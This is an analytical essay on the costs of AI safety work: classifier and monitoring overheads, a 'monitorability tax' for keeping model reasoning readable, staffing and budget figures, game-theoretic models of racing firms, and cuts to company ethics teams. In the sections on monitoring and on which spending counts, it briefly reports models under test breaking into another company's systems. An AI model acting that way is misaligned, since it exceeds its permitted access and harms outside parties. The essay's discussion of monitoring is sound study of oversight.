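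An overhead can therefore fall because the main model takes more compute to run. Anthropic's 1% is an estimate for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, one of its larger models, so some of the improvement since 2025 may come from measuring against a larger model, though most of it probably doesn't. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on the newer version, reports that combining a very light first check with a small classifier cut computation a hundredfold compared with using that classifier on everything, and that the combination could also be more robust. *Exstill* points out that savings of this kind tend to involve a loss elsewhere, since the stronger check runs only on what the first one flags.

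OpenAI gave a much higher figure in August 2026, when it said its new safety monitoring takes "roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored" (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, 2026). The monitoring covered all use of a model called Astra, as well as training and tests in which other advanced models could use tools. A spokesperson said the cost reflected internal research and that customers wouldn't pay for it.

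The twentyfold difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures doesn't measure how efficient their safeguards are, because the safeguards do different jobs. Anthropic's classifiers look mainly for misuse by customers, while OpenAI's monitoring looks for misbehaviour by the model itself, which may take much more reading. OpenAI also didn't say how much of its computing power it monitors. If it monitors a tenth, the monitoring adds 2% to the total, and if it monitors all of it, 20%. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to customers' use of Astra whenever the model uses tools, and according to *Exstill*, the company says this takes significant computing power.

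### Keeping the model's reasoning readable

Some safeguards work only if people or other AI systems can follow a model's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured what developers give up to keep that reasoning readable, and called it a "monitorability tax".

The researchers trained a family of models, the largest with about a hundred times as much pre-training compute as the smallest. They compared models that did equally well on tests of mathematics, science and programming. A small model that reasons at length can match a large one that reasons briefly, and its written reasoning reveals more of how it reached its answer. One likely explanation is that a large model can do more of its reasoning inside the network without writing it down.

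The small model's longer reasoning usually takes more inference compute. Suppose the large model writes 1,000 tokens at 4 units of computing power each, and the small one needs 6,000 tokens at 1 unit each. The small model then uses 6,000 units instead of 4,000, a tax of 50%. A company could also keep its computing budget fixed and accept a slightly less capable model. The same choice would then produce a performance tax.

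These numbers are invented. There is no single rate, because the tax depends on which two models a company compares and how long each one reasons. OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The comparison also leaves out waiting time, which may matter more to customers than computing power if the small model has to write six times as much. OpenAI thinks developers may have to accept such a tax as they use more capable models where mistakes matter more.

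### Sending requests to a weaker model

Anthropic's practice of passing some of Fable 5's requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 may save computing power. If 5% of requests went to a model that costs half as much to run, inference costs would fall by 2.5%, more than offsetting a classifier that adds 1%. Measured only in computing power, the alignment tax of these safeguards could therefore be negative.

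The alignment tax falls elsewhere, partly in the weaker answers and partly on companies that build software on Fable 5, which have to adapt that software. Anthropic's guide for these companies, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, lists three changes to plan for: handling refusals, having another Claude model retry the request, and new billing rules. If 10,000 companies each needed one engineer for a week, the work would add up to about 200 years of one engineer's time, none of which would appear in Anthropic's accounts.

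Anthropic also began to keep all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days to investigate new attacks and reduce false alarms. Storage is cheap, but some business customers may not want anyone to keep their data. Mowshowitz lists this policy among the reasons Anthropic struggled against its rivals in the third quarter of 2026, along with the strength of Astra and customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's other models. Nobody has worked out how much of the lost business each reason explains.

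### What companies reveal about their safety budgets

Anthropic has published one direct measure, an estimate that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter. If half of that went to research and development, which is a guess, safety's 6% share would be about $300 million. A single week may not be typical, because the share falls whenever a large training run begins.

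The figure also covers only research and development, so it presumably excludes the classifiers that check customers' requests. Safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model does, so a company can put a larger share of its people than of its chips into safety. Anthropic made this point, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let outside evaluators track figures like these, which would make them more credible.

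The cover of Anthropic's share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), says that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. The directors must therefore consider safety, but this duty doesn't set an amount to spend on it.

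Mowshowitz's ten main takeaways from Anthropic's prospectus include $131 billion in hand and about $800 billion in compute commitments, but no safety budget. He thinks the company is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". He may be right, but a prospectus is meant to sell shares, and investors don't usually pay more for a company that promises to bear extra costs. The prospectus is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic spends on safety.

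Money may not be the main limit on safety work. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of its "Moonshot R&D" safety projects from mid-May to the end of September because it wanted to use the resources for a more urgent safety goal. Anthropic had billions in the bank, so it was probably short of specialists' time.

Headcounts are the most common substitute for budget figures. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that four companies had about 373 full-time safety staff, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI had about 200 of them, and xAI had two or three.

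Any such count depends on who is included. If 1,000 other employees spent a tenth of their time on safety, they would add the equivalent of 100 full-time staff and raise the total by more than a quarter. Safety's share of staff is also very different from its share of spending. Even at $1 million a year each, 373 people would cost less than 1% of the nearly $40 billion a year that Anthropic alone now spends on compute and infrastructure. The gap between the companies is harder to explain by differences in definition, since no plausible definition would raise xAI's count from two or three people to 200.

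Job postings are less informative about safety, though they are easier to check. Denain and Hutcheson found that research made up 12% of open jobs at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in early March 2026, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28%. They don't give a separate figure for safety jobs, which would fall partly under research and partly under other categories. OpenAI's 21 jobs in chip development were 3% of its postings, which implies about 700 in all and only about 50 in research, so a few new listings could change the research share. One listing may also lead to ten hires or none, and a company that hires hundreds of salespeople lowers the share of safety jobs without cutting any.

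Publications are probably the worst substitute. One count covered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. An AI model decided from the titles which were about safety. The share about safety seemed to be rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic, which surprised the author.

Critics soon pointed out that the count had missed many of Anthropic's alignment posts, which appear only on a separate website. DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to language models, which makes its safety share look small. The most serious objection is that companies rarely publish research that would help rivals build better models. Suppose a company runs 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects, and publishes 15 of the first and 5 of the second. Safety would make up 75% of its publications but only 20% of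 its projects. The author had already conceded that the method counts a short post the same as a long paper, and that its connection to real priorities is doubtful.

### When a high rate is affordable

An expensive precaution may add little to the total cost if a company rarely needs it. Suppose a company uses a method that costs a hundred times as much as usual, but only for the riskiest 0.1% of an AI system's actions. Each of those actions costs an extra 99 times the normal amount, which raises the total by 9.9%. The company could, for example, use a slower, more thoroughly tested model for decisions about training new AI systems and the ordinary model for reformatting spreadsheets.

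This calculation depends above all on how well the company can identify risky actions. If it also flags 1% of the harmless ones by mistake, the total rises by about 109% instead of 10%. Missing a dangerous action lowers the total, because the company doesn't pay for the precaution. A method that misses half the dangerous actions therefore looks cheaper than one that finds them all, so the cost means little unless the company also reports how many it misses.

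The calculation also assumes that risky actions are about as large as other actions. If each one takes ten times as much computing power, the same 0.1% of actions makes up about 1% of the computing, and the hundredfold method nearly doubles the total. A difference that large seems quite likely, because helping to train a new model takes far more work than answering a question about a recipe. Picking out the risky actions also adds work, because every action has to be checked.

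A company can avoid some of the sorting by arranging its work so that only a few steps can do serious harm. Most firms already do this with money by giving only a handful of employees access to the bank account and requiring everyone else to ask.

Anthropic's systems flag about 100,000 records of AI agents' work each week for further checks, and people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority, according to IT之家. If each review took an hour, 50 records would take one person a little over a week, while reviewing all 100,000 each week would take about 2,500 full-time staff.

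Leike's 1,000% tax on alignment research is affordable for a similar reason, except that here the small share is a share of the budget. The tax raises the cost of the research from 1% to 11% of the cost of the new model. For a $2 billion model, the research would cost $220 million instead of $20 million. The extra $200 million is a lot of money, but it is a tenth of the model's cost, whereas a 1,000% tax on the whole model would add ten times its cost.

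Leike's condition that the tax must not grow much from one generation of models to the next matters because the increases multiply. If the AI systems that do the research for the next model are so restricted that they need eleven times as much computing power again, the research would cost 121% as much as the model it is meant to make safe. The example also assumes that the original 1% is right, and nobody knows how much research it takes to align a system more capable than any that exists.

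He describes a second case in which the percentage hardly matters. If a fixed amount of research would solve the problem for good, society only has to be able to raise the money for it in time. For example, research that costs $1 billion before the tax would cost $11 billion after it. If governments and companies could raise $100 billion, they could afford either, so a lower tax would save money without changing the outcome. The tax would decide the outcome only if the research cost nearly as much as they could raise even before the tax.

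Whether safety work is worth the resources also depends on how much it reduces risk. In Gan's model, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the probability of a catastrophe from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% if the danger is greater to begin with. But these results depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured.

### Which spending counts

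Much of the work in the hypothetical bill has more than one purpose. Suppose $90 million of the $210 million also makes the assistant more accurate and better at following instructions, $30 million also protects the company from thieves and hackers, and $20 million pays for tests the law requires. The other $70 million serves only alignment.

| What the total includes | Total | Share of the $5 billion spent on the model |
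|---|---|---|
| Everything | $210 million | 4.2% |
| Without product quality | $120 million | 2.4% |
| Without product quality or security | $90 million | 1.8% |
| Without product quality, security or legal compliance | $70 million | 1.4% |

The best total depends on the question. An otherwise equal unaligned system would also have to follow instructions and be protected from theft, so $90 million is closest to the alignment tax as defined. That total includes the tests required by law, because they are still alignment work. For a company that wants to know how much it could save by cutting alignment, the better figure is $70 million, since it can't lawfully skip those tests. By the same reasoning, much of Leike's 5–20% would drop out, because OpenAI had good commercial reasons to train InstructGPT anyway.

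Real spending is harder to divide between safety and business. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 screen for dangerous requests about biology and cybersecurity, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. Anthropic argues that such copies could reach the public without safeguards, but stopping them also protects its business. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after models under test broke into another company's systems. The monitoring should make such behaviour less likely to do harm, and it also protects OpenAI from lawsuits.

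One way to divide a shared cost is to estimate how much the company would save if it gave up on alignment but still wanted a good product. If it would still buy 400,000 of the 500,000 human comparisons to make its answers more helpful, only $2 million of the $10 million is alignment spending. This works better than splitting the cost evenly, but only the company has the necessary information, and it may prefer to report a large figure to regulators and a small one to investors.

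Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, face the same problem with computing power. They want AI companies to record what all their chips are doing and to publish how much goes to making models more capable, and they propose a line between capability research and other research in a separate supplement. Anthropic's 6% depends on where the company drew that line. If another 3% of its research compute went to making Claude more truthful, counting that work as safety rather than product quality would raise the share from 6% to 9%.

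## Whether competition makes cutting safety the rational choice

A company that knows the cost of its alignment work can compare it with the gain from skipping that work, and the gain depends partly on its rivals. In an example with invented numbers, two firms share revenue of 100 equally, and safety work costs each of them 10. If only one firm skips it, its product comes out sooner or costs less, so it takes 60 and leaves its rival 40. A firm that skips it also has an expected loss, L, from its own accidents, for example through lawsuits and cancelled contracts. The table gives one firm's profit.

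| | Rival pays for safety | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm pays for safety** | 40 | 30 |
| **Firm skips it** | 60 − L | 50 − L |

Whatever its rival does, skipping safety work changes a firm's profit by 20 − L, so the firm earns more by skipping whenever L is below 20. Half of the 20 is the saved safety cost, and the other half is revenue that would otherwise go to the rival. But if both firms skip, neither takes revenue from the other, so each earns 50 − L instead of 40, which is worse if L is above 10. If L is 15, for example, each firm does best to skip, and both earn 35 instead of 40. If L is above 20, a firm earns more by buying safety, even if its rival doesn't.

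Competition changes the decision only when L is between 10 and 20. Below 10, the two firms would skip safety even if they merged, because the merged firm would save more than it lost. The upper limit rises with the revenue a firm can take from its rival by skipping safety. If that firm took 80 instead of 60, safety would pay for itself only when L was above 40. Leike argues that customers leave over even a small alignment tax, which implies that the upper limit is high.

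These sums leave out harm to outsiders, which is an externality. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. In those cases, L is likely to be small compared with the damage. A law can raise L for both firms, and firms caught in this trap can gain from it. If the threat of fines raised L from 15 to 23, both firms would pay for safety and each would earn 40, 5 more than before.

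### A race with one winner

The two firms choose once, and each loses only some revenue if the other gets ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the first team to finish builds an AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

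A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But with n equally careful teams, the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss are equal when

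s = μ/(en),

and teams choose complete safety if this number is 1 or more. With two bitter enemies (e = 1) and a μ of 1, each team chooses a safety of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two enemies come to mind losing only half as much, they choose complete safety.

The most capable team wins in every version of the model. All the teams cut their precautions to get ahead, but the same team would have won if none of them had, and its AI is now more dangerous. Likewise, the two firms in the earlier example both skip safety and still share the revenue equally.

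The danger falls as μ rises, because skill then matters more than risk-taking and a team gains little by cutting safety. Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. With two bitter enemies and a μ of 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if nobody knows anyone's capability, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if everyone knows everything. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble by cutting safety. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts its safety just enough that the runner-up would gain nothing by undercutting it. A leader that is 0.1 ahead of a bitter rival chooses a safety of 0.1, which means a 90% chance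 of disaster.

These results depend heavily on e. A company that considered a careful rival's success nearly as good as its own would hardly cut its precautions. If Cowen is right about what the heads of AI companies believe, e is above zero, but nobody knows by how much.

### Why firms may race towards something they fear

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the only disadvantage of safety to a team is a worse position in the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead gives each firm limited resources to divide between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). Safety lowers the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe, but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger part of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

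The model also has a critical number of firms, above which firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Below that number, each firm expects to gain from reaching AGI. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that firms keep racing because others are racing and a catastrophe would also hit a firm that had stayed out, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

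Joining a race can be rational for a firm even when it makes a catastrophe more likely. Suppose every firm would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and the other firms' race already carries a 30% chance of one. A firm that stays out expects to lose 30. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 32%, but the firm also gets a chance at a prize, worth 5 on average, so its expected loss falls to 27. Every firm can reason this way, although all of them might prefer that nobody raced.

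Competitive pressure would explain why the head of an AI company might, without hypocrisy, warn of disaster, ask for regulation and spend billions on a faster model. A rule that binds every company relieves the pressure on each one, so a company may want regulation even if it has no smaller rivals to hurt. Critics who see calls for regulation as a plot against smaller rivals may therefore be wrong about the motive. But both motives lead to the same public statements, so we can't tell from the statements alone which one a company has.

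The effect of limiting firms' resources depends on how many firms there are. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on its danger reverses at the critical number of firms. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may make development safer when there are few firms, because each can pursue both safety and speed. In that case, a cap on computing power could make development less safe. The economists also find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to a slower pace if its rivals believe the commitment, because they should then slow down too.

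### When rivals can watch and respond

Real companies can change speed when they see what a rival is doing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a sprint. Knowledge of how to keep AI safe advances at a steady rate, slower than a sprint, that neither firm controls. The firms face no danger while the more advanced firm's capability stays within what that knowledge can handle. Once it goes further, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's, and development costs nothing.

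The firms can race, or they can pace themselves so that capability never outruns safety. Which is rational depends on how dangerous racing is compared with how profitable it is. In the simplest version, the danger jumps to a fixed level as soon as capability passes safety. Suppose that both firms' profits grow 20 percentage points a year faster if both race than if both pace themselves, and that a firm's own extra speed adds 40 points to its profit growth when its rival's speed stays the same.

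| Yearly rate of disaster while racing | What self-interested firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | Race |
| Between 20% and 40% | Race or pace themselves, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 40% | Pace themselves |

The two limits correspond to the 10 and the 20 in the two-firm example. Above the lower limit, both firms would be better off if both were careful. Above the upper one, a firm does better by being careful even if its rival is careless. In the one-off example, a firm between the limits can only lose by being careful. Here, it can promise to be careful for as long as its rival is, and to race for ever if the rival starts racing. Since the rival would soon have to share its gains with a racing competitor and face the danger, it may do better to be careful too.

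But a firm that expects its rival to race regardless should also race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead would lower its value by only about 1.5% if it stayed within safe limits until its rival caught up and then raced, compared with racing from the start. That loss is enough to make racing from the start the rational choice. Even careful firms keep racing if capability is already far ahead of safety, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

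The first row of the table is the most worrying for the public. At a 10% yearly rate of disaster, both firms prefer to race, so neither would want an agreement to stop, and competition isn't needed to explain the racing. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, and note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would pace themselves more readily.

Faster safety research reduces the danger directly and also makes restraint easier. If safety knowledge advanced at 90% of a sprint's speed instead of 50%, firms would gain much less by racing, and the limits in the table would fall from 20% and 40% to 4% and 8%. But firms between the two limits might still race.

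Secrecy makes restraint harder. When firms can see only the models their rivals have released, a firm can race in secret and build a lead before anyone responds. If rivals can discover secret progress after a delay, restraint lasts only if that delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that a firm could gain by letting outside evaluators report on its unreleased models.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge increases the danger. In their model, a team uses the knowledge to make a final choice about how much safety to give up, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's it uses the knowledge to catch a rival that breaks away. Fudenberg and Koh's model probably fits AI companies better because they compete for years, but a company that learns its rival is only weeks behind may still panic.

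### How much of the speed comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much faster three companies would develop AI if they raced than if they followed a common rule. It adds rivals to the single-company model from Gan's paper on who gives up computing power for safety research. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research. Another 5% goes to safety, and the rest serves customers.

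A company that finishes early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. A year's lead multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5, so a company a year ahead of both its rivals wins 55% of the time. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three companies.

Gan assumes that racing companies use half their computing power for capability research, finish in 18 months and have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe. The time and the probability come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The other rows of the table are results of the model.

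| Scenario | Computing power for capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, a lead matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three companies, a lead doesn't matter | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
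| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule is the single research share that maximises the companies' combined value. It may not be best for society, because that value leaves out customers and everyone else a catastrophe would harm.

To see why racing is so much faster, consider a company deciding whether to accept one more month of delay. The delay reduces the cumulative hazard, which is roughly the sum of the monthly risks of catastrophe. Under a common rule, the companies accept the month if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. A racing company accepts it only if the reduction is at least

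Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0825.

Here N is the number of companies, r is the discount rate, κ is how strongly the prize depends on finishing early, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first part, 0.0075, is three times the discount rate because the company counts only a third of the danger it creates. The remaining 0.075 comes from the fear of losing the prize.

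Without a reward for finishing early, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which is over nine tenths of the improvement a common rule would bring. But removing the reward would achieve much less if each company already had to count all the danger from its own research, because that change alone would lower the chance to 33%. Averaged over both orders of making these two changes, the reward explains about 65% of the difference between racing and the common rule. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, the reward explains only 44%.

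Restraint by one company reduces the chance of catastrophe much less than a common rule does. If one company slows to the pace the rule would set, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35% and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, compared with 6% under the rule. The rivals' response is in the direction that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect from a credible commitment. But Gan also shows that when the prize is small compared with what a company keeps even if it loses, a little restraint by one company can make the others speed up.

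More safety work makes the companies race faster. When Gan raises every company's safety share from 5% to 25%, the companies put all their remaining computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. A common rule with the same safety share would lower it to 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026 to have little effect on speed. In the accord, six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and audits but no limit on how fast they develop.

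If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would keep under the common rule. In practice, companies would delay publication or keep some findings private. The model also covers only the danger of AI pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, so it leaves out what criminals might do with the published findings.

The main weakness of these results is that Gan assumes that companies are racing and then works out how strongly a lead must matter to explain it, so the model can't show that they are racing. The model also predicts that if racing carries less than about a 12% chance of catastrophe, companies would put more than half of their computing power into research even with no prize for finishing first. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5–10%, although those figures aren't specific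 to a race at full speed. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that face a small risk to themselves go fast even without pressure from a rival.

### Where competition makes firms more careful

In the race models, developers win by being faster. If customers reward safety instead, competition can encourage investment in it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies one company that provides an AI model and several competing firms that build on it. For example, travel agencies might use the model as a chatbot. If it gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency faces fines or a damaged reputation. Both the agencies and the provider can pay for more safety training.

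An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more holidays, partly by taking customers from other agencies. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole, so each agency spends more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. This is the opposite of the two-firm example, where a firm took revenue from its rival by skipping safety.

Suppose five agencies offer moderately similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), and doubling the safety training data halves the extra accident costs that training can remove. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the agencies choose about 53% more safety data than would maximise their joint profit. This is still about 3% less than would be best for the agencies and their customers together, even before counting any direct harm to customers from accidents.

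The provider has a weaker incentive because it bears none of the accident costs. It benefits from safety only through the fees agencies pay, which it negotiates after paying for the safety training. Suppose $6 million of training would save five agencies $2 million each, and the provider can get half of any savings through higher fees. It would spend $6 million to earn $5 million, so it doesn't do the training, even though the agencies would be willing to pay a total of $7 million for it. Each agency negotiates separately, so nobody makes that offer. A subsidy or a minimum standard for the provider could help, but Tsoy warns that too strict a standard might drive it out of the market.

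Tsoy's model covers smaller errors that become rarer with more training data, but excludes catastrophic risk. It assumes that extra safety training doesn't make the AI less useful. It also has only one provider, so it doesn't cover races between providers. It is therefore compatible with the race models. For example, travel agencies may compete to have the most reliable chatbot while the companies that supply the underlying models compete to release the next one first.

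A company may also slow down to let a rival take the risks. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may release AI too early when being first brings an advantage, but may also wait too long so they can learn from a rival's experience. A race to the bottom is more likely when the firms' technologies are more alike.

### An experiment with a race

All of these models assume that firms calculate their interests correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They paired participants and asked them to choose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each round.

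In the game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), playing Unsafe always earned more in the round itself than playing Safe: 2.4 points instead of 1 against a Safe opponent, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. But a winner could then lose everything, with a probability equal to the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser kept the points from each round without this risk.

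Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses, and the data supported neither. Players who faced a maximum risk of 90% played Unsafe about as often as those who faced 60%. Players' willingness to take risks, measured in a separate test, didn't predict how often they played Unsafe either.

The rules may explain the first result, because they make even a tiny lead very valuable. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe earns 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins outright unless they lose everything, which has a 10% chance of happening when the maximum risk is 90%. That strategy averages about 99 points, or 103 when the maximum risk is 60%. So a player who used Unsafe sparingly had little reason to care which group they were in.

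Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people played Unsafe more often after their opponent had just done so. In the two most detailed regressions, an opponent's Unsafe move raised the odds of an Unsafe reply by 80–90%, which would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 65%. People whose first move was Unsafe also tended to play Unsafe more often later.

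The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. On average, players who were behind played Unsafe more often. In the regressions, when both players had just played Safe, each step ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe move by about a fifth or a quarter. But this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed regressions, and only just (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). For a player who had just played Unsafe, the estimates were slightly in the opposite direction. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so the experiment needs repeating with the new hypotheses registered in advance.

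Pham and colleagues had AI models play the same game. The models differed greatly in how they responded to risk and to their opponents, and a model could state the rules correctly but lose track of the race. AI models are therefore a poor substitute for additional human players.

### What carries over to real companies

The experiment gives some support to the idea that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another, the part of the race argument that people most often take for granted. But a player was unharmed if the opponent won and then lost everything, and a player who was behind couldn't suffer a setback at all. A real company that is behind would still suffer in a worldwide catastrophe, whoever caused it, so the experiment may exaggerate how reckless such a company would be. It more closely matches ordinary accidents, such as a faulty product that ruins only its maker.

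Even when companies share the risk, they may not be careful enough. In Gan's model, each of the three companies counts only a third of the danger it adds, and none counts the harm to the public. But shared risk does give companies a reason to want the others to slow down, and so to support an agreement or a law.

Whether such an agreement would last depends partly on the number of companies. When there are only two, each can easily see if the other broke its promise, and most of the hopeful results come from Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms. With five or six companies in several countries, a broken promise is harder to spot, and the other companies may disagree about how to respond. But five or six companies are still few enough for outside evaluators to visit them all.

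AI companies also have reputations to protect, because they hope to sell to the same hospitals and banks for years, whereas participants in the experiment played only briefly against one opponent. Reputation raises L in the two-firm example, and may raise it above 20 for mistakes that customers notice, as in Tsoy's model. It does little to prevent a disaster that has never happened before, because a company can keep a good reputation until it causes one.

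Regulation could change the choice more reliably, but the kind of rule needed depends on the harm. A fine for bad advice gives a travel agency a reason to improve its chatbot. If the damage could exceed what a company can pay, a government would have to act beforehand, by requiring safety work or limiting the speed of all companies at once. The participants in the experiment faced neither kind of rule.

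The models also differ in whether competition reduces safety effort. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, teams or firms give up safety to go faster. In the other two race models, safety effort is fixed and the danger comes from speed. A company could therefore spend as much on alignment as it promised and still race dangerously, so an unchanged safety budget is only weak evidence of restraint. Determining whether companies have actually cut their safety work requires examining their record.

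The biggest unknown is how much a lead matters, which nobody has measured for AI. In Gan's model, halving the importance of a lead cuts capability research from 50% of computing power to 8%, and doubling it raises that share to the maximum of 95%. A company that is three months late may win back most of its customers if they can switch to a better model in an afternoon, but the same delay could decide the race if the first company to automate its own research pulls further ahead each month.

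## What AI companies have cut and what they have paid for

AI companies have dissolved ethics teams, shortened safety tests and withdrawn promises. They have also withheld models from the public and stopped expensive training runs. For each cut, we need to know whether the company really did less alignment or ethics work, whether it or its employees gave cost or competition as the reason, and what else could explain the decision.

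Only cuts made to avoid the alignment tax support the argument that the tax pushes developers to cut safety work. If a company that is losing money dismisses half its staff, including ten people who work on AI ethics, it saves their salaries, but it would have dismissed them even if their work had barely delayed its products. A company that cut its safety tests from eight weeks to one so that it could release a model seven weeks earlier would be avoiding the tax itself, in the form of delay.

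### Ethics teams and a promise of computing power

The early cuts mostly hit teams that studied the social effects of products, such as bias against particular groups. Elon Musk, for example, bought Twitter in October 2022 and within days dismissed about half its staff, including the people who looked for bias and other harms in its algorithms (Knight, 2022, *Elon Musk Has Fired Twitter's 'Ethical AI' Team*). Musk said he had no choice because Twitter was losing over $4 million a day. He was cutting costs of every kind, so the layoffs are weak evidence about the cost of ethics work.

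Meta broke up its Responsible Innovation team, which had about two dozen members who examined the possible harms of new products. Horwitz (2022), in *Facebook Parent Meta Platforms Cuts Responsible Innovation Team*, reported that Meta expected most of them to do similar work elsewhere in the company. In November 2023, Meta also split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to the group that builds generative AI products, but said it would keep investing in responsible AI. Ethics specialists who join a product team may gain influence or may end up writing product code, and outsiders can't easily tell which happened.

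Microsoft's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020, according to *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (Schiffer and Newton, 2023). A reorganisation in October 2022 left it with about seven, and Microsoft dismissed them in March 2023 as part of 10,000 job cuts. In a recorded meeting, a vice-president explained the reorganisation by telling the team that the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft kept a separate Office of Responsible AI and said it had increased the number of people doing such work overall. The recording is good evidence that Microsoft was in a hurry, but weaker evidence that this team was slowing it down.

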